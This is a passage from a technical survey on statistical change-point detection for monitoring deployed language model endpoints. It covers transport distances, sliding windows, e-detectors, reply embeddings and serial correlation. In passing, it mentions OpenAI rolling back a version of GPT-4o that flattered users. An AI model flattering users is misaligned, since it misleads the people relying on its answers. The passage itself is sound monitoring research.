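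With shorter windows, the statistic responds faster to a change but is noisier. Werenski and colleagues tested different window lengths on a synthetic series of 3,300 ten-dimensional observations with nine changes. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all detection thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of reported changes that are real, and recall is the share of real changes that the detector reports. Lengthening the windows from 25 to 200 observations raised the score from 0.329 to 0.657 for the Sinkhorn divergence, from 0.377 to 0.767 for rank energy, and from 0.631 to 0.886 for soft rank energy with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

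In that series the shortest stretch between changes had 200 observations, so even the longest windows could fit inside it. A window that spans two changes mixes different distributions. For example, OpenAI began to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. If each window had held a week of replies, at most three sevenths of a window would have come from the new version, and the energy distance would have reached at most 18% of its full value. Noise shrinks as $1/n$, so the longer windows would have had less of it, but the signal-to-noise ratio would still have been only 43% of that for three-day windows.

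Ahad and colleagues add that when a series is cyclical, each window should cover at least one full cycle. Otherwise the detector may mistake the ordinary difference between two parts of the cycle for a change.

### A benchmark on five data sets

Werenski and colleagues compared six statistics on real data. Two of the data sets contain accelerometer readings from people who switch between activities such as walking and climbing stairs. The others record the movements of dancing bees, the heartbeat of a patient, and a satellite-style image of farmland taken from an aircraft. The image is not a time series, but they read its pixels row by row and counted each change of crop as a change point. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for five of the statistics:

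| Statistic | Activity 2016 | Activity 2011 | Bees | Image | Heartbeat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rank energy | 0.740 | 0.598 | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.473 | 0.647 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 0.679 | 0.578 | 0.764 | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.601 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.678 | 0.652 | 0.763 | 0.252 | 0.441 | 0.557 |
| MMD | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.566 | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.546 |
| Rank energy | 0.596 | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.312 | 0.482 | 0.427 |

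The averages are the published ones, although the five scores for soft rank energy average 0.642. Soft rank energy leads only because of the image. On the four real time series, it averages 0.62, while the Sinkhorn divergence and the Wasserstein-1 distance both average 0.63. The image is also an odd test of a sliding window, because it has 54 changes in 500 pixels. Changes are therefore typically about nine pixels apart, while each window held ten pixels.

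A reported change counted as correct if it fell within a set margin of a labelled one, such as 200 readings for the activity data and ten for the bee data. Because changes are frequent, these margins cover up to 35% of the 2016 activity data and about half of the 2011 activity data, the bee data and the image. A detector that picked times at random would therefore often be right, which inflates precision.

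The ranking also depends on the set-up. When Masud and Aeron ran an earlier comparison on the 2016 activity data, rank energy scored 0.718 and MMD 0.658, the reverse of their order in the table. They had also padded the short bee recordings with zeros at both ends, which alone considerably improved the scores of two competing methods.

Rank energy did poorly in the later benchmark, which fits the theorem that it can be large for tiny shifts, and the smoother curves from soft rank energy fit its Lipschitz bound. The benchmark shows how well each statistic's peaks line up with the labels, but not whether a universal threshold would work. Werenski and colleagues varied the threshold over all possible values, and for a second measure they picked the best value after seeing the labels, whereas someone monitoring an endpoint has to choose a threshold before knowing about any change.

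### Learning which differences matter

Some changes are real but unimportant, and a general-purpose distance has no way of knowing which. Ahad and colleagues use labelled examples to adjust the cost in the Sinkhorn divergence. They replace the squared distance between two observations with

$$C_{ij}=\lVert L(x_i-y_j)\rVert^2,$$

where the matrix $L$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Around each labelled change they cut out short stretches of data, some from before it and some from after. From these they build triplets, each with a stretch $X$, a similar stretch $X^s$ from the same side and a dissimilar stretch $X^d$ from the other side. Training then minimises

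$$\sum\max\bigl\{0,\ c-S_L(X,X^d)+S_L(X,X^s)\bigr\},$$

where $S_L$ is the Sinkhorn divergence with the new cost. A triplet stops contributing once the divergence across the change exceeds the divergence on one side by the margin $c$. At each step the algorithm solves the transport problems with the current $L$, and the resulting plans give the gradient that updates it.

Learning the cost from 15 labelled changes in the bee data, 12 for training and three for validation, raised the detector's score from 0.556 to 0.682. This score is the area under a curve of true positives against false positives, so it is not comparable with the table. The matrix gave most weight to the bee's heading, whose variance often changed at the labelled times. The score rose more, from 0.567 to 0.931, on a synthetic series in which only one of 50 coordinates changed. For that series, Ahad and colleagues also penalised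 the size of the entries in $L$, which pushed most of them towards zero. The score did not improve on the heartbeat data, where the windows held only three observations.

For a language model, the labels could come from known updates, but the learned cost would then be more sensitive to the kinds of change that those updates made. If $L$ maps a direction to zero, the detector misses any change along that direction, however large. The divergence also ignores the order of the observations inside each window, with or without a learned cost.

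### Why a search needs its own threshold

The more dates a detector tests, the more likely it is that at least one looks unusual by chance. With only eight word counts, we can calculate this effect exactly. We rank the replies from shortest to longest, subtract the average rank of 4.5 from each rank, and add up the results from the first reply to a chosen split. If nothing has changed, the absolute value of the sum at the middle split is at least 7 with probability 4/70, or 5.7%. It is at least 7 at one or more splits in 4,032 of the 40,320 possible orderings, or 10%.

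Longer series make the problem worse. Song simulated sequences of 120 independent observations and scanned them with five statistics, including energy distance and MMD. At each candidate split, the statistics compared the observations before it with those after it. Thresholds set for the middle split gave false alarm rates of 0.042 to 0.057 at that split. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest value over 73 candidate splits, the rates rose to between 0.301 and 0.512. The rate would have been 0.98 if the 73 tests had been independent, but neighbouring splits share most of their data. Thresholds set for the largest value brought the rates back to between 0.041 and 0.061.

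Shuffling gives such a threshold even when the distribution is unknown. The tester shuffles the whole series, repeats the entire scan, and records the largest value each time. Each repeat must also redo any other choice that the detector makes after looking at the data, such as the window length or $\varepsilon$. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, Zhao and Feng (2026) derived large-sample thresholds for their scans, but found them noticeably inaccurate at moderate sample sizes and turned to shuffling. They shuffle whole observations, which preserves the correlations between each observation's coordinates.

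This takes a lot of computation with the Sinkhorn divergence. A series of 1,000 replies has 801 positions for a pair of 100-reply windows. Scanning the original order and 999 shuffles therefore takes 801,000 comparisons, each with its own Sinkhorn runs.

Ranks make it easier to set a threshold for the largest $z_t$, but only if the detector ranks the whole series once. The sliding-window algorithm of Werenski and colleagues ranks each pair of windows separately. For ordinary rank energy, this gives every $z_t$ a known null distribution. But the distribution of the largest $z_t$ also depends on how neighbouring values vary together, which in several dimensions is not guaranteed to be the same for all data. If the detector matches the whole series to one set of reference points, the largest value has the same null distribution for all data, provided there are no ties. With soft ranks, the threshold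 depends on the data, but one Sinkhorn run is enough for all the shuffles.

A detector with a valid threshold can still report the wrong date. In one of Song's simulations, the distribution of 200 coordinates changed after observation 60, while the mean and covariance stayed the same. A scan that links similar observations and counts the links across each split detected 499 of 500 changes, but its median estimate of the date was observation 34. The energy distance detected 487, with a median error of two observations.

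### ART

Cui, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, obtain a universal threshold for almost any kind of data by reducing each observation to a single score. The scoring rule can be as complex as a neural network and can learn from the series being tested, provided it ignores the order of the observations. If nothing has changed, the scores are then exchangeable, so their ranks $R_1,\dots,R_n$ are equally likely to come in any order. A tiny amount of random noise breaks ties.

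The test statistic is a function of the ranks alone. One choice is the largest sum from the word-count example, rescaled:

$$T=n^{-3/2}\max_{t}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Bigl(R_i-\frac{n+1}{2}\Bigr)\right|.$$

To find the p-value, the algorithm draws random orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$ and computes $T$ for each, without refitting the scoring rule. If ties are broken at random, the p-value is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis for any number of orderings. Cui and colleagues suggest 200.

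This controls false alarms whatever the scoring rule, but the power depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the rule scores each reply by the distance of its embedding from the average embedding, and the embeddings shift in one direction exactly halfway through the series. The overall average then lies midway between the old and the new replies. If the two groups scatter symmetrically, both are equally far from it, and the scores show no change. A rule that sorts the replies into clusters would probably separate the two groups. The power also depends on the statistic. The rank sum above does not detect a change when the June replies have 10, 11, 19 and 20 words. Cui and colleagues offer a likelihood-based alternative that responds to any change in the distribution of the scores.

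To find several changes, the method ranks the scores again within many intervals chosen in advance. Because each score is a single number, the ranks within an interval follow from the ranks in the whole series. The largest statistic over all intervals therefore still has a universal null distribution. The algorithm picks the narrowest intervals whose statistics exceed the threshold. With probability at least 95%, every interval it reports contains a real change.

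The same idea can check dates flagged by another detector, such as a sliding window with the Sinkhorn divergence. The tester computes the ART statistic on a window of fixed length around each date and keeps the dates that pass a threshold valid for all possible dates at once. The chance of keeping even one date with no change in its window is then at most 5%, even though the dates come from the same data. All these guarantees assume independent observations.

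### Monitoring without an end date

These methods analyse a series that is already complete. A live monitor tests again whenever new data arrive, so false alarms accumulate. One test an hour is 720 tests in a 30-day month, so testing at the 5% level would produce an average of 36 false alarms a month from an unchanged model. Overlapping windows do not change this average, but they make the alarms cluster.

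The usual measure for this setting is the average run length, the expected time until the first alarm when nothing has changed. Independent hourly tests at the 5% level have an average run length of 20 hours. To get one false alarm a year on average, each test needs a level of 1/8,760, and therefore at least 8,759 shuffles. The waiting time still varies widely, with an 8% chance of a false alarm within a month and a 63% chance within a year.

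A stricter aim is to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. One way is to choose the tests' significance levels so that they never add up to more than 5%. If the levels shrink as one over the square of the test's number, the test at hour 720 has a level of about 0.00000006. Song points out that such a detector requires very strong evidence for a late change.

### Adding up evidence

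Testing each window separately also wastes information, since a run of mildly unusual hours never triggers an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running total,

$$S_t=\max\{0,\ S_{t-1}+D_t\},$$

where the score $D_t$ tends to be negative before a change and positive after it. For the word counts, $D_t$ could be the number of words minus 17, halfway between the March and June means. The March scores are −3, −2, −2 and −1, so the total stays at zero. The June replies of 17, 18, 20 and 21 words take it to 0, 1, 4 and 8.

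This score requires knowing in advance what June will look like. Wang and Xie (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets*, construct a score from 20 observations on each side of a candidate time. Around each sample, they consider all distributions within a certain entropy-regularised transport cost. They find the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart, and compute $D_t$ using the best rule for separating them. Without the entropy term, both distributions would put all their probability on the observed points, so the rule would give no score to a new observation that differs from all of them.

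The detector was tested on series of 200 observations with a change in the middle, using thresholds that kept the false alarm rate at 5%. It detected 69%, 82%, 53% and 56% of changes in four synthetic cases, compared with 66%, 75%, 42% and 45% for a version with unregularised transport. With 100 trials per case, chance could explain any one of these gaps. A neural-network classifier did far worse than the detector in the first case, at 12%, and about equally well in the last, at 58%. The detector needs 20 observations after each candidate time, so it detects changes with a delay.

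### E-values and repeated looks

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a one-euro bet against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with one euro and keeps reinvesting the payout cannot expect to make money. The probability of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20, however often the gambler checks the balance. Similarly, a monitor that multiplies its e-values and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided each e-value has an expected value of at most one given everything that came before.

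Suppose an unchanged endpoint refuses at most 2% of a set of test prompts, and the tester worries about a rise to 10%. Each refusal multiplies the balance by $0.10/0.02=5$, and each answer multiplies it by $0.90/0.98\approx0.918$. At a 2% refusal rate, the expected factor is $0.02\times5+0.98\times0.918=1$. If the rate is 10% from the start, the balance reaches 20 after about 36 replies.

A late change is harder to catch, because the balance shrinks while nothing happens. After 500 unchanged replies it is typically below a hundred-billionth of a euro, and the monitor would need about 340 replies at the new rate to raise an alarm. E-detectors solve this by starting a new bet at every step. Song credits them to Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo and describes two forms. With $E_t$ as the e-value at step $t$, and both balances starting at zero, they are

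$$R_t=(R_{t-1}+1)\,E_t,\qquad C_t=\max(C_{t-1},1)\,E_t.$$

The e-Shiryaev–Roberts detector $R_t$ adds up the values of all the bets, and the e-CUSUM detector $C_t$ takes the largest value. The logarithm of $C_t$ is a cumulative sum with $D_t=\log E_t$.

One new euro enters $R_t$ at each step, so the expected value of $R_t$ is at most $t$ when nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off at time $T$, when $R_T$ reaches a threshold $A$, the same reasoning gives $\mathbb{E}[T]\ge\mathbb{E}[R_T]\ge A$. The average run length is therefore at least $A$. The same bound holds for the e-CUSUM detector, since $C_t$ never exceeds $R_t$. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and an unchanged endpoint may well set off such a detector eventually.

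The refusal monitor takes one step per reply. At ten replies an hour, that is 87,600 steps a year, so setting $A=87{,}600$ would give an average of at least a year between false alarms. If the refusal rate rose to 10%, the monitor would need about 135 replies, or 13.5 hours, to detect the change.

Energy distance and the Sinkhorn divergence give e-values only indirectly. A permutation test based on either one gives a p-value $p$, and $1/(2\sqrt p)$ is a valid e-value. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which gives an e-value of 15.8. If the test runs once an hour, a threshold of 8,760 guarantees an average run length of at least a year, and four e-values of 15.8 in a row would exceed that threshold.

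Multiplying these e-values is safe only if each test adds new evidence, which overlapping windows do not provide. Reusing one reference sample causes a subtler problem. If the March sample happens to be unusual, every later batch will look different from it, and the monitor will repeatedly count the same chance difference as new evidence. Comparing each new batch with all the earlier data avoids this. If nothing has changed and the test breaks ties at random, the resulting p-values are independent.

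The comparison weakens after a change because the earlier data gradually come to include replies from after the change. Ten days after a change that followed 30 days of steady behaviour, these replies make up a quarter of the earlier data, and the energy distance has fallen to 56% of its original value. A pair of sliding windows stops detecting the change much sooner, because the windows no longer differ once both lie after it. Adjacent windows are also bad at detecting slow drift. If a small shift in the mean builds up evenly over ten windows, neighbouring windows differ by a tenth of the total, and the energy distance between them is about a hundredth of its value for the whole shift.

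Song describes an online kernel detector, by Wei and Xie, that avoids both weaknesses by comparing recent windows of several lengths with a fixed historical sample. Its threshold comes from an approximation to the average run length, so it does not need to multiply p-values. The longest window needs to grow only logarithmically with the target run length, and the computation for each update stays bounded however long the monitoring lasts.

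## How are a model's responses turned into data that transport can compare?

Optimal transport compares sets of points using a cost for moving any point to any other. Word counts and accelerometer readings are already numbers, but a model's reply is a string of tokens, so a monitor has to map each reply to a point before running any of these tests. A poor choice of map can completely hide a change in the model's behaviour.

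One of the simplest maps records only whether the model refused. Suppose that a tenth of the test requests concern chemistry and another tenth concern medicine. In March the model refuses all the chemistry requests and answers everything else. In June, after an update, it refuses all the medical requests instead. The refusal rate is 10% in both months, so data from this map would not show the change, however many requests were tested.

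### Changes that a map hides

Song, whose theorem on unchanged summaries covers this case, calls it representation blindness. In precise terms, let $\varphi$ be a fixed map that turns each observation into a point. Suppose that the observations are independent, with distribution $P$ before a change and $Q$ after it, and that $\varphi(X)$ has the same distribution under $P$ as under $Q$. Then any test that uses only $\varphi(X_1),\dots,\varphi(X_n)$ satisfies

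$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{change from }P\text{ to }Q)=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no change})\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the test's false alarm rate.

To prove it, note that $\varphi$ maps each observation separately, so the mapped observations are independent too. They follow the distribution of $\varphi(X)$ under $P$ before the change and under $Q$ after it, and these two distributions are the same by assumption. The mapped sequence therefore consists of $n$ independent draws from a single distribution, as it would without a change. A test that depends only on this sequence raises an alarm with the same probability whether or not a change occurs.

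In the refusal example, an observation $X$ is a request and the model's reply to it. The tester draws requests from the same mix each month. The map $\varphi$ records only whether the model refused, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, so $\varphi(X)$ is 1 with probability 10% in both months.

More precise measurement doesn't help detect a change that the map discards. In one of Song's simulations, each observation was a covariance matrix estimated from 12 or 40 measurements, and the change rotated the true matrix without altering its eigenvalues. A scan of the full matrices detected 72% of changes with 12 measurements per matrix and all of them with 40. A scan of the eigenvalues alone detected 5% with 12 measurements and 3% with 40.

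The proposition assumes a fixed map. The tester can get a map suited to the change by training a classifier to tell March replies from June replies, but must then retrain it for every shuffle or train it on separate data.

Such cancellation occurs on real benchmarks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses public benchmark results to compare compressed models with the originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, yet in half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on only 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) had already described such "flips" across several compression methods.

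### Comparing replies prompt by prompt

A tester can find these changes by recording which prompt each reply answers. In the refusal example, the refusal rate on each chemistry request drops from 100% to zero. With five replies from each month to just one of those requests, the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

With several prompts, the tester can compute a statistic for each prompt and add them up, as Leshin and colleagues do with energy distance. Gao and colleagues get the same effect from a kernel that is zero whenever two replies answer different prompts. If all prompts are equally common, their MMD is proportional to the average of the MMDs for the individual prompts.

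Transport can be handled similarly by making the cost between replies to different prompts infinite. The entries of $K=e^{-C/\varepsilon}$ for those pairs are then zero, and the plan splits into a separate plan for each prompt. With $m$ equally common prompts, the regularised cost is the average of the separate costs plus $\varepsilon\log m$. The self-costs contain the same extra term, so it cancels, and the Sinkhorn divergence is the average of the separate divergences. Computing them separately also takes less computation. With 25 prompts and 20 replies to each, the separate tables have 10,000 entries in total, while a single pooled table would have 250,000.

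Pooling the replies without their prompts lets opposite shifts cancel. Up to a constant, energy distance and MMD are squared distances between average feature vectors. If $\Delta_x$ is the change in the average feature vector for prompt $x$, then

$$\Bigl\lVert\frac1m\sum_x\Delta_x\Bigr\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_x\lVert\Delta_x\rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the pooled distance and the right-hand side is the average of the separate distances. They are equal only if every prompt shifts in the same way. If a model used to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and now does the reverse, the pooled distance is zero.

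Pooling replies across prompts also adds noise. Suppose average reply length has a standard deviation of 50 words across prompts, the lengths of replies to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 words, and an update adds three words to every reply. A test on means needs about 2,200 replies a month for a 50% chance of detecting the change if it shuffles replies across prompts, but only about 20 a month if it shuffles them within each prompt.

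When an update shifts the replies to every prompt slightly in the same direction, subtracting each prompt's average over both months together and pooling what remains works better than adding up separate statistics. For a small shift, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, or five with 25 prompts. Opposite shifts can cancel in the pooled data, so a careful tester would compute both statistics and calibrate the larger by shuffling within prompts.

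Matching by prompt also shows whether a stable refusal rate hides changes in individual decisions. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 prompts about biological research to three versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three trials changed from answer to refusal and three changed the other way, so the rate was stable because nearly all the decisions stayed the same. Version 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered, with no changes in the opposite direction.

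### What to record from each reply

The main options differ in what they cost and what they leave out.

| Record of each reply | Change it keeps | Change it loses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score, such as refusal or toxicity | the behaviour scored | everything else | text and a scorer |
| First token | how replies begin | anything later in the reply | one token of text |
| Log probabilities of the first token | small shifts among the likeliest tokens | later text, sampling settings | an API that returns them |
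| Embedding of the whole reply | wording, topic and tone, as far as they move the vector | details that barely move the vector | full text and an embedding model |

Scores are the easiest to interpret. For a yes-or-no score, transport adds nothing, because the transport cost between two samples is just the difference between their rates of "yes". A graded score gives a whole distribution to compare. Dima and colleagues compare such distributions for their linguistic features with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions.

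The scorer also makes errors. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compares replies to the same prompts under different server conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 63 changes, but manual review found that only 17 were genuine. If the scorer always gives the same text the same label, the wording must have differed in the other 46 cases too. In those cases, a monitor using this scorer would detect a real change in the output but wrongly report it as a change in whether the model refused.

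Storing only a daily average score can make a change in the number of replies look like a change in the model, because averages over fewer replies vary more. Song gives the same warning about covariance matrices estimated from varying numbers of measurements.

### First tokens and log probabilities

The first token is cheap to collect and needs only a simple cost. If moving between any two different tokens costs 1, the transport cost is

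$$\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ in the two months. Replacing each token with an embedding changes the cost but loses no information, provided that different tokens have different vectors. A switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" would then count for less than a switch from "Sure" to "Sorry". This is useful to someone who cares about meaning, but it makes harmless-looking symptoms of an update harder to detect.

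At low temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change in the model leaves that token in place. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, show that prompts on which two tokens nearly tie behave very differently. Take a prompt with only two plausible first tokens, whose scores differ by $g$, and let $p$ be the probability of the likelier one. If an update moves the gap by a small amount $\delta$, their squared signal-to-noise ratio for one reply is

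$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}.$$

At temperature $T=0.1$, this ratio is $25\delta^2$ for an exact tie and $0.0045\delta^2$ when $g=1$, so one reply to the tied prompt is as informative as about 5,500 replies to the other. At $T=1$ the values are $0.25\delta^2$ and $0.20\delta^2$, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. As $T$ goes to zero, the ratio grows without limit for ties and shrinks to zero for all other prompts.

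Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Each request then gives a vector of numbers instead of a single draw, and the ordinary distance between vectors can serve as the transport cost. In earlier work, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return between 5 and 20 log probabilities. The tokens listed can differ between requests, so when one is missing, the researchers fill in the lowest value from that request, since the true value cannot be higher.

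Their test compares average log probabilities, so it may miss a change that affects only the spread. If an update sent half of the requests to a server with slightly higher values for a token and half to one with slightly lower values, the average could stay the same. Energy distance or the Sinkhorn divergence on the same vectors would respond to the difference. But if the API reports log probabilities calculated at $T=1$ whatever the sampling temperature, a change in temperature leaves the distribution of the vectors the same. No test on these vectors could then detect the change, which is another case of representation blindness.

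### Embeddings of whole replies

An embedding model converts a reply of any length to a vector, but it is not guaranteed to give different texts different vectors. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) notes this about Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the embedding model in one of its experiments. The theorems that prove energy distance and the Sinkhorn divergence are zero only for equal distributions therefore apply to the vectors, and both measures may be zero even when the distributions of texts differ.

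A string kernel avoids the embedding model but has blind spots of its own. With the position-by-position kernel of Gao and colleagues, the distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i\sum_v\bigl(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\bigr)^2$$

for a single prompt, where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$. Only the token frequencies at each position matter. Suppose that a model used to write "red car" or "blue van" equally often and now writes "red van" or "blue car". The MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole replies would detect this change, but among long replies it may find no matches at all.

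Embeddings also give unequal weight to different parts of a reply. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Edits at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than edits at the end. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found the opposite bias when they compared texts using the model's internal vector at the last token. This comparison did not detect random token replacements near the start. Averaging the vectors of all tokens reduces this problem but loses information about how they are spread. Depending on the embedding, a monitor may therefore detect a new opening phrase easily and miss a new disclaimer at the end, or the reverse.

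Extra embedding dimensions make a change harder to detect when they contain only noise. In Song's simulations, a scan with energy distance detected a shift in the mean of one coordinate 84% of the time in 5 dimensions, 36% in 50 and 16% in 200. When the spread of every coordinate increased instead, the detection rate rose with dimension, from 19% to 88% to 100%. Projecting embeddings onto fewer directions helps only if those directions contain the change.

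The embedding model also sets the scale of the transport cost, and therefore how strongly a given $\varepsilon$ regularises. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between random pairs of online comments of 0.924 for DeBERTa, a general language encoder, and 0.111 for mpnet, a sentence encoder. For unit vectors, these correspond to average squared distances of 0.15 and 1.78, so the same $\varepsilon$ is about twelve times larger relative to the data with DeBERTa. Replies to a single prompt usually lie closer together than random comments do, so it makes sense to set $\varepsilon$ from distances within prompts.

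Text length can affect measured similarity. In an experiment in the same paper, researchers cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With BGE, another sentence encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the excerpts grew longer, although the writers and topics stayed the same. Subtracting the average vector did not remove this effect.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of long texts more to averaging over passages whose meaning changes than to length itself. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examines 368 embedding components over 4,410 examples and finds none strongly correlated with length. Weak correlations in many components can still combine into a stronger one. With BGE, a comment's similarity to the average direction correlated at 0.60 with the logarithm of its length.

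A change in reply length is a real change in behaviour, so an alarm it triggers is not false, but the alarm does not show that the content has changed. Testing length separately and embedding only the first 50 tokens of every reply would help to distinguish the two, though the embeddings would not reflect any change after the fiftieth token.

Identical replies invalidate the exact thresholds of rank tests, but not thresholds obtained by shuffling. The software can merge identical replies into one point that carries their combined weight. If each month's 200 replies contain only three distinct answers, the Sinkhorn algorithm then needs a table of at most nine entries.

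If someone updates the embedding model between the first round of replies and the second, the same text gets two different vectors, and the test may report a change in an endpoint that has not changed. An embedding model behind an API can drift just as the monitored model can. The safest course is to store the original replies and keep a fixed local copy of the embedding model. If the tester has to replace that copy, they can embed all the stored replies again with the new one. The same precautions apply to a language model that scores replies for refusal or toxicity.

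### Transport distances between collections of text

Researchers have begun to use transport to compare whole collections of text, mainly to judge how closely a model's output resembles human writing. Kornhardt and colleagues represent each text by the cloud of internal vectors that a language model computes for its tokens. They project each cloud onto a random line, where sorting replaces the search for a transport plan, and use a second random projection to reduce the sorted values to one number per text. The method then compares two collections by solving a transport problem on a line, and combines the results over thousands of random projections. The result is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which needs no entropy term and therefore no $\varepsilon$.

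They compared 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 real ones from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Texts from an ordinary language model, which writes one token at a time, were at a distance of 22.2 from the real ones. Models that refine a whole text in many steps mostly scored between 19 and 37, with one at 48, and a model that used only two steps scored 71.1. A second sample of real text scored 2.1, so sampling alone produces a distance of about that size. In another experiment, they gradually replaced varied texts with copies of a single one. The distance rose sharply, while a standard measure of fluency improved from 14.1 to 8.9 and the average variety of tokens within each text stayed the same.

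Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, use a Sinkhorn distance between embeddings. They had a small Qwen model continue human-written biographies at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and compared its continuations with the human ones. The distance was lowest at 0.6 and 0.9 and larger at 1.2. They did not subtract the terms for each set's distance to itself, which biases the measure towards outputs that cluster in the middle of the human ones. That bias would favour the lowest temperature, but 0.3 did not have the lowest distance, so the bias cannot explain the whole pattern.

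Neither team tested whether a deployed model had changed between two dates. Other papers use the Sinkhorn divergence to train models. *WASD* (2026) describes how to train a small model to imitate a larger one by reducing the divergence between their output distributions. The method in *ENIGMA* (2025) comes closer to comparing versions, since it measures the divergence between a model in training and its original version, using average internal vectors from up to 512 replies. It adds the result to the training objective with a weight of 0.01 to keep the model near its starting point. An outside monitor could not copy this directly, because the method requires the model's internal vectors. A monitor would also need a threshold for deciding whether a difference is real, which a training penalty does not.

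## What goes wrong when outputs are not independent or stationary?

Every threshold computed by shuffling relies on the assumption that, if nothing has changed, any other ordering of the same replies was equally likely. Replies from a live endpoint can break this assumption if they depend on one another, as the messages in a conversation do. They can also break it if their distribution varies over time without any update, for instance because users ask different questions at weekends. A series is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its joint distribution the same. Depending on the cause, the test may raise false alarms or miss changes, or its users may have to decide what "no change" should mean.

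### Serial correlation

Suppose a monitor sends a request every few minutes, and each reply resembles the previous one because conditions on the server persist. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1) series,

$$X_t=rX_{t-1}+e_t,$$

where the $e_t$ are independent noise. Observations $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$, so the variance of the mean of $n$ observations is

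$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Bigl(1-\frac kn\Bigr)r^k\Bigr]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

At $r=0.5$ the last factor is 3, so a series of 120 observations has an effective sample size of 40, meaning that it estimates the mean only as precisely as 40 independent observations would.

Shuffling single observations destroys the correlation between them, so the difference between the means of a series' two halves varies too little across shuffles. For example, if the real difference has three times the variance of the shuffled ones, a test at the 5% level rejects beyond 1.96 standard deviations of the shuffled differences, which is only 1.13 standard deviations of the real ones. An unchanged series exceeds that threshold about 26% of the time. A longer series does not help, because the ratio of the variances stays at 3. Energy distance and MMD have the same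 problem, because both are squared distances between average feature vectors.

Searching for the date of a change makes false rejections even more common, even when every shuffle repeats the whole search. Song simulated 1,000 unchanged AR(1) series of 120 observations with $r=0.5$ and scanned each for the largest difference in means. The test rejected 488 of the series when Song shuffled single observations. Song then shuffled intact blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the correlation inside each block. Song also measured power on 500 series whose second half was higher by 0.85 standard deviations.

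| Shuffled unit | Number of units | False alarms | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 120 | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 24 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 12 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 8 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 6 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Short blocks fail because shuffling them still breaks the correlation at every block boundary. Blocks of 5 give a variance factor of 2.2 and blocks of 20 give 2.8, while the true factor is 3. The 94.8% in the first row means little because the same test also rejects nearly half of all unchanged series.

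The low power in the last row is partly due to the small number of blocks. Six blocks have 720 possible orders, and 72 of them keep the first three blocks together in one half, which gives the same difference between the halves as the original order. If the scan peaks exactly in the middle, the p-value therefore cannot fall below about 10%. A larger shift would make the peak land there more often and so would be harder to detect. With eight blocks the corresponding share is 2/70, or 2.9%, as it was for the eight word counts. A tester who wants to reject at 5% needs at least eight blocks, and preferably many more.

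The alternative to blocks is to estimate the inflated variance directly. The long-run variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{LR}}=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k,$$

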